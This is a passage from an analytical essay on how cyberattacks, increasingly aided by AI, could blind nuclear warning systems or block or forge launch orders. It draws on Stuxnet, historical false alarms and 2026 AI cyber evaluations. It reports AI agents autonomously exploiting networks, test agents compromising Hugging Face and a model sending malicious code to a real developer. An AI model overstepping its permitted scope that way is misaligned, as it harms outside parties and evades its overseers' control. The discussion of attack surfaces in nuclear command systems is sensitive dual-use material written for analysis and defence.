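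Healey's point matters for NC3 because a state trying to stop a nuclear launch might need only a few hours of paralysis and would have little reason to hide afterwards. The attackers at Natanz wanted to keep damaging centrifuges for years, so they had to avoid being noticed. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence about how much damage an attacker would do in a war. Their long preparation is stronger evidence for Lindsay's argument, because a sudden attack requires just as much knowledge of the target and gives the attacker less chance to correct mistakes.

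### The attempt against North Korea

According to a Reuters report in The Star, *US tried Stuxnet-style campaign against North Korea but failed* (2015), the United States tried the same approach against North Korea at about the same time and failed. An American intelligence source said Stuxnet's developers had made a related virus that would activate on machines with Korean-language settings. A former senior intelligence official said the campaign, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), never reached the core machines of the nuclear weapons programme. He blamed North Korea's extreme secrecy and the isolation of its communications.

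The obstacle in North Korea was probably access rather than the payload. North Korea had centrifuge technology from the same Pakistani network as Iran, and experts thought it probably used similar Siemens control software. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA, said that Stuxnet could deal with both countries' equipment, "but you still need to get it in". Iranian engineers used the internet widely and dealt with foreign companies, while North Koreans needed police permission to own a computer and their country had one main internet connection, through China. An attacker therefore had fewer people and devices to compromise on the way to the target.

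The attackers may have made some progress. An analyst at the security company Kaspersky said that software related to Stuxnet had infected a computer in North Korea in March or April 2010. David Albright thought that American agents had probably tried to gain access through suppliers in Iran, Pakistan or China.

The story depends on anonymous sources, one of whom had only heard of the failure, and the NSA declined to comment. If it is accurate, an air gap protects much better when little traffic crosses it, and a poor, closed state can have that protection without being good at cyber security. Even a successful attack might not have achieved much, because North Korea probably had a second enrichment site and also had plutonium, which does not require centrifuges.

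### An enrichment plant and a command system

Lindsay points out that Stuxnet took years of careful preparation although it targeted only nuclear fuel production, and he expects the NC3 of a working deterrent to be a harder target. The difficulty depends partly on how often the system runs. Natanz enriched uranium around the clock, so the attackers could strike about once a month and change their method when they were dissatisfied. Some parts of NC3, including radars and communication links, also run continuously, but no state has sent a real launch order since 1945, and Britain's drills use separate encryption. Malware meant to interfere with an order might sit idle for years while the defender replaced the equipment around it. Even at Natanz, Iran later changed the number of centrifuges in each group, which Langner says would have made the pressure attack useless.

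Timing would also be much more demanding. It made little difference to the attackers whether an Iranian centrifuge broke in March or in May. An attack on a launch order has to take effect when leaders are trying to send it and last until they can no longer retaliate, which could be days for a British submarine. If the target is behind an air gap, the attacker may be unable to trigger the attack remotely and would have to program the trigger conditions into the software beforehand. Lindsay adds that military networks change once a war starts, as equipment is damaged and the defender switches to backup methods, so an intrusion prepared in peacetime may soon stop working.

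Partial success was enough at Natanz, where destroying 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges wasted Iranian money and effort, and the attackers lost nothing by leaving the other 8,000. If an attack disabled the same share of North Korea's estimated 60 warheads, more than 50 would still be usable. Partial disruption of NC3 would help an attacker who could destroy or intercept the remaining weapons, but on its own it would leave the target able to retaliate with most of its arsenal.

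The attackers at Natanz could see some of their results. Every three months the IAEA published how many groups of centrifuges were running, and infected computers with an internet connection sent information back to the attackers' servers. Nobody publishes comparable reports on a nuclear command system. The United States reportedly tried to sabotage North Korean missiles, but outsiders could at least see those fail in flight tests. An attacker who had tampered with the system for sending launch orders might not learn whether the sabotage had worked until the other side tried to send one.

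## What advanced AI adds to a cyber operation

Stuxnet's makers spent years preparing the attack, which included building a working replica of the target. AI systems can now do parts of that work in hours. In 2026, companies and government testers showed that AI can find unknown flaws in widely used software, write code that exploits them and take over small, undefended networks without a person guiding each step. There is much less evidence that AI can attack secret targets, stay hidden or cause an effect at a chosen moment, and an attack on NC3 would require all three.

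On 7 April 2026, the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but held the model back from general release. Anthropic reported that it had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected organizations access so that they could repair important software before similar models became common. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic's unreleased AI model* names Microsoft, Google, Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia among the first members. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, say that Anthropic did not train the model specifically to find zero-days. Its abilities came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, so any developer of strong general models could expect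 similar results.

### Learning the target

An attacker first has to learn what equipment the target uses, how the parts connect and who maintains them. AI helps most once the attacker has a copy of the software. Customers usually receive only machine code, not the human-readable source code that programmers write. Working out what a program does from its machine code is called reverse engineering, and it used to be slow work for specialists.

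OpenAI tested its GPT-6 Astra model on this skill in 2026. The test used 262 machine-code files made from 19 privately developed programs, so that the model could not simply recall the source code. The programs covered network protocols, file formats, malware removal and firmware. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, with four attempts at each file, Astra met all six goals on 99.2% of them, compared with 68.7% for the company's previous model.

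Obscurity therefore protects custom-built military software less than it did, if the attacker can get hold of the software. OpenAI gave Astra the files, but a spy, an intruder or a corrupt supplier would have to obtain the equivalent from a nuclear command system. AI can also sort stolen documents and intercepted messages quickly, but it can't help with information nobody has collected, such as a procedure that officers may keep only on paper in a safe.

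### Finding flaws

Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a program's source code, an isolated computer to run it on and a short request to find a security flaw. They ran many copies of the model at once on different files. Each copy read the code, identified possible flaws and ran the program to check for them, and another copy then reviewed its report. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

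Anthropic still hired security contractors to review reports before sending them to the software's maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 reviews. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), which draws on early users of Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, suggests that results may depend less on full autonomy than on how well people direct and check the models.

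It is less clear how far Mythos Preview improved on earlier models at this stage. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organizations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and the same amount of searching with older models might also have found many of the flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the library and raised four false alarms. Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026) reported that Anthropic's previous public model had found about 500 zero-days in open-source software.

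An attacker who has the code for part of an NC3 network would benefit from being able to search it cheaply for flaws, whichever model made that possible. The doubt about Mythos matters more for judging how much advantage a lead in AI gives, because a defender with last year's model may be able to find most of the same flaws.

### From a flaw to a working exploit

To take advantage of a flaw, an attacker needs an exploit, which is code or input that makes a system do what its owner forbids. AI became much better at writing exploits in 2026. Anthropic's previous model had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and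 had a complete one the next morning.

Epoch AI combined about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit writing, into a single index. On that index, Mythos Preview was roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval: three to 13 months). According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried by the model's ability to join several exploits into a complete attack, since one flaw rarely gets an intruder far.

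Good defences still stopped Mythos Preview in some cases. It found flaws in the core of the Linux operating system that an attacker could trigger remotely, but could not exploit any of them in several thousand scans because Linux has several layers of protection. It did take full control of Linux machines where it already had an ordinary user's access. It also found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart, but could not turn it into a working attack.

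Later models went further. In September OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its safety framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes this level as the ability, with the right tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and supervised it only to ensure safety and check its results. Within 29 hours it had built a chain of exploits that broke out of a version of the browser without some of the usual protections, and it took 12 more hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Anthropic reports that its later model, Mythos 5.1, equals or exceeds Mythos 5 across the company's internal cyber tests.

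Results from an outside test were more mixed. The security company Irregular set Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but solved none in the hardest category and did not succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's browser and Irregular's hardest targets were different systems, and "hardened" has no fixed meaning, so both results can be right. A nuclear command network may or may not be secure enough to resist the model, and secrecy does not guarantee that it is, since even a facility as secretive as Natanz used default passwords.

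### Getting in and moving around

The most useful tests of a whole intrusion come from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An attacker must complete 32 steps. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), these include exploring the network, stealing passwords and moving between machines, and the goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and GPT-5.5 finished in three.

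In all these runs, AISI gave the model access to the network at the start. An attacker on NC3 would first have to gain that access, and where an air gap protects the system, a person or a device would have to cross it. The tests therefore do not cover the step at which the American attempt against North Korea's nuclear programme reportedly failed.

Models have also broken into real systems from outside. OpenAI acknowledges that in July 2026 agents taking one of its cyber tests compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the victim was a working business with its own defences. But Hugging Face is designed to exchange files with strangers over the internet, unlike a network that carries launch orders. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that in a British test the model tried to reach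 a target through an outsider by submitting malicious code to a developer, who refused it.

### Staying hidden

Irregular found almost no progress in evading detection. Astra succeeded in 52% of attempts at the evasion tasks, compared with 51% for the previous model. Over the same period, average success at finding and exploiting flaws rose from 85% to 100%.

AISI's test networks had no defenders watching them and no penalty for setting off an alarm, so a model that succeeded in half its attempts could try again after a failure. A spy agency that trips an alarm in a foreign command system may lose access it spent years gaining, and the defender will start looking for other intrusions. AISI says it cannot tell from its results whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system, and it is building tests with active monitoring.

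Evasion matters less to an attacker who needs to stay hidden only until the war starts. But that attacker must still spend months breaking into the network, studying it and planting malicious code, and detection at any point in that time could ruin the plan.

### Producing the effect at the right time

A cyber operation against NC3 might make a radar miss a missile or stop a message from arriving. The closest public test is another AISI simulation, Cooling Tower, which Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, the kind of computer system that runs machinery, as at Natanz. Mythos Preview failed at first, but it got stuck in the ordinary office computers, so the failure showed little about its skill with machinery. The newer version was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in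 three of ten attempts.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65% (95% confidence interval). But the result does show that AI can now sometimes carry out attacks on control systems when the network is undefended and the model starts inside it.

Attacking physical equipment requires work that software alone cannot do, such as the trials that Stuxnet's makers apparently ran on real centrifuges. AI could design such trials and interpret their results faster, but the trials themselves would take as long as before. A simulation could replace some trials only if the attacker had good measurements of the real equipment.

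AISI scored the models it tested on how many steps they completed. It did not require them to lie dormant for months and then act within minutes of somebody else's decision, as an attack on a launch order would. A more capable model might write software that adapts by itself to changes in the network. Running a large model inside the target would need far more computing power than old military equipment is likely to have, so the attacker would probably have to build the ability to adapt into a small program beforehand.

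### Why success on common software may not carry over

Some practitioners doubt that the laboratory results mean much for real operations, even against ordinary companies. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, head of the security company Semgrep, calls Mythos "a real technical advance" but says the alarm goes beyond what anyone knows about its use in the field. There are more specific reasons to be cautious about applying the results to nuclear command systems.

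Models learn better when they can try things. When Mythos Preview looked for the most common type of flaw, it could run the program as often as it liked, and a standard tool could automatically confirm whether a crash was real. Anyone can do the same with Linux or a smartphone, because both are easy to obtain. But an attacker can't buy a copy of Britain's message-handling system or the computer in a North Korean launch vehicle, and without one has to test on the real system, where each failed attempt risks discovery.

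Models also start with a great deal of information about common software from their training. In one OpenAI test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different known flaw in the same program and used that. It would have no such information about a system that has never appeared in public. The reverse-engineering results show that a model can succeed without this information, but only when it has the machine code to analyze.

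Age can make a system easier or harder to attack. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in the operating systems OpenBSD and FreeBSD had survived for 27 and 17 years respectively, so old code can hold serious weaknesses that every earlier reviewer missed. Old military equipment may also go without repairs for decades. But it often has few connections through which an attack could arrive, and some parts of the chain have no code to exploit, such as the sealed card in an American submarine's safe or a handwritten British letter of last resort.

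However, nuclear command systems are only partly custom-built. Many military networks use commercial operating systems, routers and databases, and the 2026 results apply quite directly to those components. Outsiders do not know how much of the command system they make up in any of the six smaller nuclear states, so nobody can tell from public evidence how much of the advance applies to these systems.

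### How a strong state could close the gap

The public tests measure a model working mostly alone. A state with a strong intelligence service would add human agents, intercepted communications, stolen equipment and its own engineers, all of which the models lack. This is the best reason not to find the limits above very reassuring. For example, if an agency stole the machine code of a radar's control computer, AI might work out in days how it works and help build a software copy for testing. Lindsay's argument that every operation needs expensive custom engineering would then be weaker, though his point about the need for intelligence would still hold.

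AI could also help attackers search more widely for a way in. They might enter through the employees, subcontractors or software of the companies that supply and maintain a command system, and Langner thought contractors were the likely route into Natanz. A human team might study a few dozen of these companies closely, while AI agents could study thousands and rank them by weakness. The agents could also write to a supplier's staff in the style of a colleague, or imitate a manager's voice on the phone, to get someone to open a file or disclose a password. An imitated voice might get an intruder into the firm that services the equipment, but it would be much less useful for sending a false launch order in Britain, where crews rely on matching cryptographic material.

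No public test has measured these capabilities against a military target. How much that gap in the evidence matters depends partly on how fast the models improve. AISI estimates the longest cyber tasks that a model can complete with an 80% success rate, measured by the time a human expert needs. In February 2026 it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, a nearly sixfold increase per year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend. The tasks were self-contained and the longest takes an expert 12 hours, so the trend cannot be extended with confidence to an operation that takes an agency years. Success rates on longer operations are also rising. Epoch AI lists averages of 29% for Mythos Preview and 37% for Mythos 5 on Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, and Irregular later recorded 59% for Astra.

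### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could have the advantage for a while, but they expect defenders to gain more in the end, as happened with fuzzers, which feed software millions of random inputs to see what breaks it. Security researchers once feared that fuzzers would mainly help attackers, but fuzzing is now a standard way to make software safer. Anthropic sells these tools to defenders, so it has a commercial interest in this optimistic forecast, but the argument is sound wherever the owner of a system can search it as thoroughly as an intruder can.

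The owner of a nuclear command system should be able to search it more thoroughly than an attacker can. It has the hardware, has the source code or can demand it from suppliers, and can test without hiding. Epoch AI reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Project Glasswing, said it got a year's worth of penetration testing from AI models in under three weeks. AISI spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration mistakes in a test copy of its research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. The meagre result at curl is encouraging because it suggests that a well-searched program can have few flaws left for the next model to find.

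An attacker who wants to prevent nuclear retaliation may have to block every route the order could take, because one working route may be enough for it to get through. This nearly reverses the common view of cybersecurity, in which the attacker needs to find only one hole. AI makes it easier to attack many routes at once, but having several routes still favors the defender as long as they are really separate. If they all use the same operating system or encryption device, one zero-day could stop them all. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and AI that is good at finding flaws in widely used components makes it more likely.

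None of this helps a defender who lacks the tools. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, and a government on poor terms with the United States is unlikely to be invited. Weaker models may be enough for much of the work. SecurityWeek reported in July that Anthropic's cheaper Claude Opus 5 was nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws, though well behind at exploiting them, and a defender mainly needs to find them. However, Anthropic blocks some uses of Opus 5, including scanning machine code for flaws. A state would need to do this for equipment whose supplier will not share the source code. Models that anyone can download do not have this block. In 2025 they were six to ten months behind the best models on cyber tasks. AISI later found a narrower gap, but it does not know whether downloadable models will match the best models' more recent jumps in ability.

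Finding a flaw also doesn't protect a system until somebody repairs it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the possible flaws it had found, partly because people had to check the reports first. Publishing a repair can help attackers for a time, because it shows them where the flaw was. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It chose 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working attacks for more than half of them. These attacks turn limited access into full control, so an attacker would already need some access to an unrepaired machine. The attacks that Carlini and colleagues describe in detail also rely on a setting that is turned off on most well-protected machines.

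Nuclear forces have difficulty fixing software flaws quickly. A faulty update could stop a valid order or weaken the safeguards against a false one, so engineers have to test each change at length. Someone then has to carry the update across the air gap, which is one way malware gets in, and install it at scattered sites. A submarine may have to wait until it returns to port. If AI cuts the time to write an exploit from weeks to hours while repairs still take months, an attacker could use a known flaw for a long time, even if the targeted state found it first.

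## Blinding or deceiving the warning system

An attacker could interfere with a missile warning at four places: the satellite or radar that detects the launch, the link that carries its data, the centre where staff and computers combine data from several sensors, and the report that reaches the leaders. How today's systems divide this work is secret, but *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), written by two American senators after a series of false alarms, describes the 1980 system in detail. Satellites and coastal radars sent data on submarine-launched missiles directly to four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the rest. An officer at SAC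 could therefore check NORAD's account of a submarine attack against the sensors, but had less to check it against if the missiles came from land.

Bad data can hide a real attack, show a false one, or make staff stop trusting their screens. Distrust is probably the easiest of these to cause, since it takes only visible errors rather than a convincing picture. Officers who doubt their equipment are less likely to act on a false alarm but more likely to hesitate over a real one or dismiss it. Hart and Goldwater found that the controllers had handled the false data well, but asked whether they could have dealt with a real attack that followed it.

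Command post staff routinely interpret ambiguous sensor readings, because heat in the atmosphere or on the ground can resemble a rocket engine. They confer whenever a detection needs explaining. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine conferences and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. Only four events in 1979 and 1980 led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior officers, and none led to the final type of conference, which brings in the president.

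### Three false alarms

The false alarm of 9 November 1979 began in the centre that combines the data. NORAD was testing its computers with a simulated Soviet attack, which appeared on the live warning displays. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes an account by Robert Gates, a former White House official. In Gates's account, Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, was told by phone that the Soviet Union had launched 250 missiles, and in a second call that the number was 2,200. He was a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems showed no launches. Ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

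PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains that officers identified the false alarm by checking the raw satellite data and contacting the radar sites, neither of which showed an attack. The simulation was realistic, so they might not have recognized it from the screen alone.

In June 1980 the error arose in the link between NORAD and the other command posts. NORAD tested this link by constantly sending a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A failing 46-cent chip began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD's own analysis was correct, but NORAD had no screen that showed what it was sending. Early on 3 June, SAC's display showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. SAC ordered its bomber crews to start their engines.

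*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the alerts from declassified documents that disagree on some details. In the first, staff at all the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false, because the sensors showed nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in an attack, and different posts saw different numbers. But the alert went on for much longer. NORAD reported all clear three minutes after the first false reading but gave its formal "no" only after 29 minutes, and SAC ended its alert four minutes after that. By then an airborne command post in the Pacific had taken off. Three days later NORAD ran the same equipment to reproduce the fault, and SAC sent its crews to their aircraft again. Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little, because officers whose sensors showed no attack still gave weight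 to a screen of random numbers.

*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes a false alarm on 26 September 1983, when the computer of the Soviet satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States and then several more. The Soviet Union had formally accepted the satellites for service only nine months earlier. The alarm apparently went up the chain of command automatically. The crew found no malfunction, but the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, saw no confirmation of a launch in the picture from the satellite's sensors and reported the alarm as false. He thought that a surprise attack was unlikely, that the United States would not start a war with a handful of missiles, and that the new system might be unreliable. Investigators reportedly found that its software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult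 lighting.

In each case somebody could check the data behind the processed warning. The errors of 1980 and 1983 were also crude. An attacker could show a plausible number of missiles, and the same number on every screen, but would still have to corrupt or cut off the independent sensor data. The Americans made such deception harder after 1980. NORAD added a display of its outgoing messages and changed the format of the test message, and under most conditions SAC's duty officers now had to compare NORAD's report with the sensors before alerting their crews. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, a separate $16 million test centre also allowed NORAD to stop testing software on the live system.

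### Many sensors, few data centres

Cross-checking has become easier since then because there are more sensors to compare. Schneider writes that strategic warning relied on a few satellites for most of the nuclear age. A digitally advanced state now draws on many sensors of different kinds, and an attacker trying to disable a large share of them would need a separate flaw and way in for each. False data from one sensor would achieve little, because software can compare it with data from the others and discard it.

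But the data have to be combined somewhere, and Schneider argues that the large centres that process them have become valuable targets, especially because they serve both conventional and nuclear missions. NORAD had a similar problem in 1981. Its system contained 84 computers, but the GAO called the communications segment the most critical element because it controlled every message in and out.

A capable state might be able to cut the power or cooling to such a centre, but generators and manual backups should keep the disruption short. Tapping its cables or radio links often requires physical access. Schneider considers it more dangerous to alter the data while the centre keeps working. If staff notice that something is wrong but cannot tell what, even small changes could lead them to distrust everything they receive. Complicated algorithms make this worse, because fewer operators understand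 them well enough to tell good output from bad.

Schneider fears that such confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use. The evidence she cites suggests that inaction is more likely, because people in war games and past false alarms have been very cautious about acting on doubtful warnings. That caution is reassuring about accidents, but it would also help an attacker who hopes to strike before the victim can respond.

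### States with few sensors

Schneider thinks sensor networks resist attack except when warning comes from a single source, or when a large set of sensors comes from the same vendor and may share a flaw. Small nuclear forces are more likely than large ones to rely on a single source, and both exceptions may apply to a state that has bought several identical radars.

A state that has only ground radars cannot check their warnings against a second kind of sensor. American radars have raised false alarms even without an attacker's involvement. In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon and, according to Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip*, reported dozens of incoming Soviet missiles. In October 1979 another radar falsely reported a launch after detecting an old rocket body falling from orbit. By 1979 the United States also had warning satellites, but a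 state without them would have to judge from radar alone. It would also have less time, since a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it rises above the horizon.

Schneider's distinction between sensors and data centres may not hold for a state with so few sensors. If one site holds the antenna, the computer and the staff who interpret the signal, a single intrusion could corrupt all of it. But those staff may see a fairly raw signal, with little software between them and the antenna, so they might notice a forgery sooner than the users of a large network would. A small system is therefore easier to blind but not necessarily easier to deceive. American satellite data reduces the problem for Britain, France and Israel by giving them a second source.

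### What AI-made evidence could do

Militaries have good reasons to add AI to warning systems. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that the arms company Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. AI could also compare a heat signature with those of earlier launches, or identify a faulty sensor by its unusual readings. Agahi cautions that detecting a launch is easier than deciding whether it is a threat, because that decision depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

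AI would also make warnings harder for an officer to check. Podvig imagines the 1980 alarm with a sophisticated AI system's assessment on the screen instead of random numbers. A call to NORAD might not have resolved the alarm if NORAD's staff did not know how the software had reached its conclusion. Just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states have explicitly said they will keep humans in control of decisions on nuclear use, according to SIPRI (2025), but those humans would still depend on what the computers showed them.

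Forged messages and images cannot make a satellite detect heat or a radar receive an echo, so on their own they would not have defeated the checks that ended the three alarms. But they could change how plausible an attack seems to an officer. Petrov did not expect a surprise attack, even though, as Forden, Podvig and Postol recall in *False alarm, nuclear danger* (2000), the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe and relations were very tense. If he had just watched a convincing fake video of the American president announcing a war, he might have judged the same data differently.

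Herbert Lin's *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* develops this concern through three hypothetical scenarios. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), AI in these scenarios shapes perceptions, contaminates intelligence and disturbs the signals nuclear states use to show their intentions. Detector Media's *Deepfakes and the Nuclear Threat* summarizes Erin Dumbacher's related argument in *Foreign Affairs* that convincing fakes, combined with automated early warning, could cause fatal mistakes. For a fake to support a false alarm in this way, an attacker would need to succeed at about the same time against both the warning system and the people judging it.

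Attackers could also target warning staff. NTI (2025), an American non-profit, lists AI-enabled attacks on the people responsible for nuclear security among the new risks. When American officers call the sensor sites, an attacker could imitate a voice to give a false confirmation, but only if the attacker also controlled the line.

There is little evidence from real crises. The Lowy Institute notes that false claims about destroyed military assets and captured soldiers spread during the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, but scrutiny soon discredited them. A warning officer may have only minutes to assess an alert, so even a fake that lasts an hour could matter. Fakes would probably make the least difference at the height of a real crisis, when an attack is already plausible.

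### A state that plans to fire on warning

A state that keeps most of its missiles in vulnerable silos may plan to launch them before incoming warheads land. An attacker can defeat that plan by hiding its own launch until the state has no time to respond, even if the state's sensors recover immediately afterwards.

Confusing the warning system could work nearly as well. In June 1980, NORAD took 29 minutes to issue its formal "no", almost the whole 30-minute flight time of a Soviet land-based missile. Officers had made up their minds much sooner, but a leader deciding whether to start a nuclear war might well insist on the formal answer.

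A false warning of attack is most dangerous to a state that plans to launch before an attack lands, because its leaders cannot wait to see whether anything explodes. False data meant only to confuse warning staff could cause a mistaken launch if it were too convincing.

Few small states could make launch on warning work, even with perfect sensors. Missile flight times between India and Pakistan, for example, are too short. The Soviet Union considered launching on warning in the late 1960s but rejected it, partly because its radars could not detect incoming missiles early enough. Of the six smaller nuclear states, North Korea may come closest to such a policy because its law allows it to strike first if it judges that an attack is near, but that judgement could rest on intelligence and politics as much as on radar.

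### A state that plans to wait

The Soviet Union chose to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Podvig explains that in peacetime its forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If an alarm seemed credible, the leaders could send a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not launch anything. The General Staff then waited for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the leaders could still decide not to respond. Podvig therefore thinks that popular accounts exaggerate the danger of the 1983 alarm. Even if senior officers had believed it, they and the leaders would have done no more than send the preliminary command.

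Blinding the warning system achieves much less against such a state, because its leaders would learn of the attack from the explosions, which an intrusion into a warning computer cannot hide. A false alarm also achieves little, because no explosions follow it.

Retaliation then depends on the weapons and links that survive. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A small force has less margin, since at the same survival rate a force of 40 launchers would have six left.

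Warning could still save some weapons and people. Leaders need those few minutes to reach shelter, and bombers need them to take off, which is why SAC had its crews start their engines on such thin evidence in 1980. Losing warning would expose France's nuclear aircraft more than a British submarine already at sea, which would be no easier to find. A few minutes would hardly matter where warheads are in storage, as they probably are in Pakistan, because crews could not move them and fit them to missiles in that time. Such a state needs days of warning, which it would get from troop movements and political signs instead of radar. Forged messages and images could be more useful to an attacker at that stage, if they persuaded leaders that a crisis was easing and the warheads could stay in their depots.

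## Blocking or forging the launch order

After leaders decide to retaliate, their order has to reach crews who may be underwater or thousands of kilometres away. An attacker can try to block it, which means closing every route it could take, or forge one, which means getting past the codes and checks crews use to recognize a real order.

### Four routes for an order

Cables carry orders between fixed sites, such as a command bunker and a missile field. An enemy can't jam a buried cable from a distance, and tapping one usually requires physical access to the line or to a building where it ends. But the routing equipment runs on software, which an intruder elsewhere in the network may be able to reach. Bombs can also cut the line or destroy the buildings it connects. Cables are no use to a submarine at sea, and a mobile launcher can plug into one only at prepared sites.

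Satellites can reach moving crews through a terminal small enough for a truck. Jamming the signal on its way up to the satellite can cut off everyone using that channel, while jamming it on its way down affects only terminals near the jammer. Military satellites resist jamming by switching rapidly between frequencies. Intruders can also attack the computers that manage the satellite and its terminals, and bombs can destroy the ground stations. North Korea has no known communications satellite of its own.

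High-frequency (HF) radio signals, between 3 and 30 megahertz, bounce off an electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere, so a truck-mounted transmitter can reach receivers thousands of kilometres away. A state can own hundreds of these transmitters, and an enemy would struggle to bomb them all. But reception varies with the time of day and solar activity, and an enemy can jam the signal or use it to locate the transmitter. A high-altitude nuclear explosion can disturb the atmosphere enough to stop HF radio for hours.

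Submarines rely on very-low-frequency (VLF) radio, between 3 and 30 kilohertz, because seawater absorbs higher frequencies much faster. A 20-kilohertz signal loses about 63% of its strength every 1.8 metres in seawater, while a 10-megahertz signal loses the same share every 8 centimetres. A submarine can therefore pick up VLF on a wire or buoy towed several metres below the surface.

VLF stations must be huge because a 20-kilohertz wave is 15 kilometres long. Their antennas hang from towers hundreds of metres high, so an enemy can easily find and bomb the stations. Jamming their signals over a wide area is harder because the jammer would also need a very large antenna. Few states have many such stations. India has one in Tamil Nadu and has been building a second in Telangana. The United States also has aircraft that can transmit VLF by trailing a wire several kilometres long.

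VLF is slow, but it can transmit a launch order in under a minute because the order is short. An American launch order is reportedly 150 characters long, which would take about 24 seconds to send at 50 bits a second if each character used eight bits. The low data rate would also make VLF a poor way to send malware to a submarine.

An intruder who wanted to stop a radio order would therefore attack the computers on shore that write, encrypt and transmit it. These computers may matter more than the number of radio links, because if headquarters relies on a single message-handling system, one failure there could disable all four kinds of route.

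### Why forging is harder than blocking

An attacker can block an order without understanding it by jamming the signal, bombing equipment, cutting the power or erasing the software in a switch, provided no route stays open. Corrupting the message can also work, because crews reject an order whose codes don't match. The sender can defend against this by repeating the message over different routes. Navies normally broadcast to submarines around the clock, so a crew would notice if the signal stopped. On a British submarine, a long silence could eventually lead the captain to open the letter of last resort.

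To forge an order, an attacker has to send a correctly formatted message with valid authentication codes on a channel the crew monitors. If the weapons have coded locks, the message must also contain the codes that open them. The crew also has to believe the order, and one that arrives in a quiet week with no earlier alert would look suspicious even if its codes were correct.

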